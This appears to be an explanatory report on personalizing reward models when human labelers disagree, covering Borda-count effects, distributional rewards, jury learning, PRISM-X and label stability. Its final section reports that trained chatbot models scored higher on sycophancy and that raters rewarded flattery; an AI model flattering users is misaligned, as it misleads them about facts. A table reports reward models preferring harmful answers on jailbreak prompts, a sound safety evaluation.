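With more than two responses, pooled votes can produce a less obvious result. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to mixed labelers ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average share of votes that a response wins against the alternatives. Suppose 60 percent of labelers rank three responses A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A:

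| Response | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

Labelers prefer A to each of the other options by 60 to 40, yet B has the highest Borda count. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes scores B 0.31 higher than A, which predicts that 58 percent of labelers will choose B over A, when only 40 percent do. Without C in the data, the model would score A higher than B.

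Voting theorists call an option like A, which beats every other option head to head, a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists passing over such a winner as a known failure of Borda voting. Passing over A isn't obviously a failure here, since 40 percent of labelers put A last and nobody puts B last. The more practical worry is that the outcome depends on which other responses happen to be in the data. A labeler's strong preference for B over A counts for more than a slight one only if she ranks other responses between the two.

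Labelers can also exploit the rule. If the 60 percent who like A falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's Borda count falls to 40 percent, C's rises to 50, and A wins.

The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of responses is compared equally often, and that the model is flexible enough to give each response any reward. Real reward models meet none of these conditions exactly. Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify a case in which pooling is harmless. If labelers' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, the reward model generally ranks responses by average benefit. Pooling is harmful when people disagree about a particular kind of response, as they do about the grant information.

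### Predicting a spread of rewards

Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a distribution for each response instead of a single number. In one version, the model outputs a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, and the probability that a labeler prefers A to B is

*Φ((μ*<sub>A</sub> *− μ*<sub>B</sub>*) ÷ √(σ*<sub>A</sub>*² + σ*<sub>B</sub>*²))*

where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. A 60–40 vote implies that the difference in means is about a quarter of the combined standard deviation. Comparisons with other responses help to show whether A and B are close in quality or opinions about them are widely spread. Another version spreads probability over a fixed set of possible rewards.

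The share of variation that the visible text explains is

*r² = variance of the means ÷ (variance of the means + average predicted variance)*

A low *r²* suggests that hidden context matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public Anthropic dataset in which labelers judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. With the fixed-set version, *r²* was 0.63 for the helpfulness labels, 0.53 for the harmlessness labels and 0.41 for the two combined, although the model was not given the criterion each labeler had used.

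They then checked how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into answering harmful requests:

| Reward model | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both sets of labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
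| Distribution, both sets, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, both sets, using the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each response by the bottom of its predicted distribution, which penalizes an answer that is very good by one criterion and very bad by the other. Predicting the distribution did not help by itself. This scoring rule makes sense for safety, but for differences in taste it would let a small group with strong dislikes block responses that most people want.

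A distribution also doesn't show which users want what. If half want detail and half want brevity, the model can detect the split but will still choose the same response for everyone.

### Juries of modeled labelers

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) predicts how each individual labeler would judge a new case. It used 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4, with five ratings per comment. The model predicts a rating from a representation of the comment and learned representations of the rater and the groups she belongs to, much as a film service predicts how a viewer will rate a film.

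Whoever runs the system then specifies a jury, such as six women and six men with certain political views. The system fills the twelve seats with raters from the dataset, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with 100 different juries that fit the description and reports the median result.

An ordinary model that ignores who is rating predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.90 points. Adding the raters' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their identities reduced it to 0.61. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. Eighteen content moderators designed juries, and the sixteen juries that Gordon and colleagues could analyze included 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the original data. These juries changed an average of 13.6 percent of the decisions, mostly on comments that divided raters.

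Part of this gain comes from the raters' offsets, because the data are ratings. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work on the same dataset in which adding just one constant per rater predicted individuals' ratings far better than a standard classifier did. That improvement would disappear if the raters compared two comments instead of rating each one.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, shows this directly with PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. People's mean ratings had a standard deviation of 11.5 points, according to *PEARL* (2026). Raj took a reward model trained on everyone's preferences and fitted a line for each person:

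*person's score = slope × reward + offset*

Fitting a separate line for each person reduced the error in predicting scores by 8.6 percent compared with one line for everybody. The share of pairs ordered correctly stayed at 68.34 percent, because an upward-sloping line never changes which of two responses scores higher. To predict a person's comparisons better, a personal model has to learn something about which responses that person likes.

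### Inferring what a user wants

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, try to learn this from a few of the user's comparisons. An encoder network turns the comparisons into a probability distribution over a list of numbers, *z*, which represents the user's preferences. The reward model takes *z* as an input along with the prompt and response. Training maximizes

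*log-probability of the user's choices − β × divergence of the user's distribution of z from a standard one*

The divergence term keeps the encoder from storing every detail of a user's labels. No one has to give her age, sex or nationality.

In the main language test, each artificial user judged responses by one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. With two types of user, the method predicted 74.8 percent of choices correctly, compared with 49.8 percent for an ordinary reward model. With four types, the figures were 61.5 and 53.5 percent. These tests favor personal models. Poddar and colleagues removed comparisons on which all types of user agreed or were undecided, and the artificial users' preferences never changed.

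Comparisons also don't determine the scale of the model's rewards for each user, so training a policy for many users at once can give some of them far more influence. Poddar and colleagues replace each reward with the average probability that the user prefers the response to others in the data, which is a separate Borda count for each user. This puts every user's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, which treats users equally but still doesn't measure who cares more.

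The reward model can also learn to ignore *z*. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that this happened in every setting they tried with four types of user. With an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 57.1 percent, no better than an ordinary reward model's 57.4. Their fix creates an opposite for each user by reversing all of that user's choices, and trains the encoder to give each pair opposite representations. Along with two changes to the network, this raised accuracy to 62.2 percent. With only two types of user, the gain was about one percentage point.

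Real people are harder to predict. *EXACT* (2026) reports that PRISM contains about 19.5 comparisons per person, and that separate reward models for ten of these people achieved between 49.6 and 58.9 percent accuracy, depending on the base model. *P-GenRM* (2026), which also uses data from groups of similar users, achieved 65.3 percent, and almost the same when every group was weighted equally. Raj's pooled reward model was right on 64.0 percent of comparisons by people whose labels were not in its training data. The test sets differ, so these figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that most of the predictable preferences in PRISM are shared by many people.

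### PRISM raters return after two years

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested personal models on the people whose preferences the models had learned. They invited PRISM's raters back after two years, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each talked with four models side by side, without knowing which was which, in four conversations on different themes.

All four were versions of Llama, mostly with 8 billion parameters. One was the original model, and another was trained on the pooled preferences of PRISM's raters. The personal model was trained on the same preferences but also learned a short code for each rater, built from components that all raters share. The last had no extra training and received a description of the participant in its prompt.

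| Model | Chosen after first response | Rating compared with original model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original | 22.0% | |
| Description in prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training produced three quarters of the personal model's gain in ratings. The remaining difference of 1.5 points out of 100 was statistically significant, but the two trained models did not differ reliably when participants ranked the models after the conversations.

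Pooling may have worked well because people mostly like the same things. Kirk and colleagues suggest another reason, that participants choose their own topics. If people who ask about religion tend to like a certain kind of answer, a pooled model can learn to give that kind of answer to questions about religion without knowing who is asking. The experiment used small models and few labels per person, so it doesn't show how much personal training could achieve with larger models or more labels.

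PRISM is also poorly suited to measuring disagreement itself, because participants wrote their own prompts and two people seldom judged the same response. The DICES dataset, described in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), has the opposite strengths. In its smaller part, 123 US raters each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, and 104 raters remained after quality checks. This design is crossed, but each rater judged each conversation only once, so it still can't separate idiosyncrasy from repeat noise.

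### Whether the labels are stable enough

A model of one person's preferences is useful only if her current choices predict her later ones. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) argues that preference labels are less stable than developers assume. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response the worker had rejected, presented it as her choice, and asked her to explain why it was better. Workers failed to notice 91 percent of these swaps, and many praised the response they had rejected.

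This result is evidence that a labeler's explanation doesn't confirm her label, not that 91 percent of labels are wrong. The workers had already made their choices, and Wu did not ask them to choose again. They also saw only one response when explaining, so they had to remember an unfamiliar text.

When Kirk and colleagues showed PRISM's returning raters the preferences they had written two years earlier, 92 percent agreed that the statement still described them. But people sometimes defend choices they never made, and they might also endorse an old statement because it is presented as their own, which weakens this finding.

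Participants who both rated and ranked the same four conversations provide better evidence of how stable preferences are. They ranked their highest-rated conversation first 68.8 percent of the time. The rank correlation between the two methods was 0.57, which means they ordered roughly 78 percent of pairs the same way. If each method departs from a person's settled preference equally often and independently, each is wrong on about 12 percent of pairs. Both measurements came from one session, so the error over weeks could be larger.

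Wu reversed some of a pooled reward model's training labels to measure the effect of errors at such rates. Reversing 10 percent lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses halved when Wu reversed 16 percent of labels for a small model and 33 percent for a larger one. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily change the ranking. For example, if 80 percent of labelers prefer A and a random tenth of the labels are flipped, 74 percent of the labels will still favor A.

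Errors on close pairs did more harm. Reversing the 30 percent of pairs that the original model found closest changed 40 percent of the small model's preferences, while reversing the clearest pairs changed 23 percent. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas undecided labelers would get about half of them right. Training on pooled labels can probably tolerate ordinary instability, but a model of one person has far fewer labels to average it out.

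### Three tests for keeping a difference

Before modeling a disagreement, a developer should check that it recurs. Labelers can judge some pairs again on another day with the responses swapped, so that a habit of choosing the left side doesn't count as a preference. If people agree with themselves 85 percent of the time and with one another 70 percent of the time, some of the disagreement is stable. If both figures are 70 percent, the disagreement looks like inconsistency in each person's own judgments, and collecting more labels will help more than modeling each labeler separately.

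A difference in what labelers want should also predict their choices on new cases. The personal model must predict held-out comparisons better than a pooled model does. For ratings, it must do better than a pooled model with an offset and slope for each person. A further check is to give the model another person's labels instead of the user's. If its accuracy doesn't fall, it isn't using the information in the user's labels, as in the failures that Kim and Kim found.

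Finally, the difference must be a legitimate basis for the decision. A labeler who always prefers answers that confirm her false belief about a drug dose will pass the other two tests, but a medical assistant shouldn't adopt that belief. If labelers disagree because some of them know more, the developer should check the facts and give the experts more weight. If they disagree about how much detail they want, the assistant can tailor its answers to each user. A forum has to keep or remove a comment for everyone, so its moderators need an explicit rule about whose judgments count, such as leaving the decision to a jury.

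### Objections to modeling each person

One objection is that a person provides too few labels. If a developer infers that someone likes long answers because she chose the longer one in 13 of 20 comparisons, the inference is weak, since 13 percent of people with no such preference would do so at least as often by chance. The usual reply is to pull each person's estimate toward the average, and to do so more strongly when there is less data. The weight on her own estimate is

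*true variance between people ÷ (true variance between people + sampling variance of her estimate)*

Suppose people's true offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points, and one person's ratings have a standard deviation of 20 around her mean. With four ratings, the sampling variance is 400/4 = 100, so her own average gets a weight of 100/200, or one half. With twenty ratings, the weight rises to 0.83. In Raj's test, fitting a separate line for each person reduced the error by 7.0 percent, and pulling those lines toward the average increased the reduction to 8.6 percent. Pulling toward the average makes better use of limited data, but it can't reveal a preference that isn't reflected in the labels.

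Group labels could fill the gap, but they risk stereotyping people and predict individuals poorly. Raj tested six characteristics, including age, region and politics, and found a reliable link only for gender, which explained 1.8 percent of the variation in people's offsets. In the experiment with returning raters, models prompted with only demographic facts received an average rating of 52. The average was 59 when the prompt also summarized the person's stated preferences and past choices, and 65 for models trained for each person. The prompted models scored lower partly because their answers were shorter.

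Juries raise the same concern because their designers fill seats by group. Gordon and colleagues reduce the risk by modeling individuals and showing how much members of each group disagree. Grouping raters is still useful for checking a system, since an overall average would not have shown that the ordinary toxicity model made larger errors for Black raters. But a designer can still choose a biased jury, and detailed juror profiles threaten privacy. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's composition, which at least lets the people affected object to it.

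Personal models might also learn to flatter. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade the conversations, and the two trained models scored half a point higher than the untrained ones on a ten-point scale of sycophancy. Each extra point of sycophancy went with an increase of 2.3 points in participants' ratings, after accounting for length and three other traits. These figures combine the personal and pooled models, so they don't show that personal training made flattery worse, but they do show that pooling doesn't protect against it, because labelers share a liking for flattery. A developer can limit the harm by personalizing only qualities such as length, tone and detail, and by using a separate judge that applies the same factual standard to everyone.
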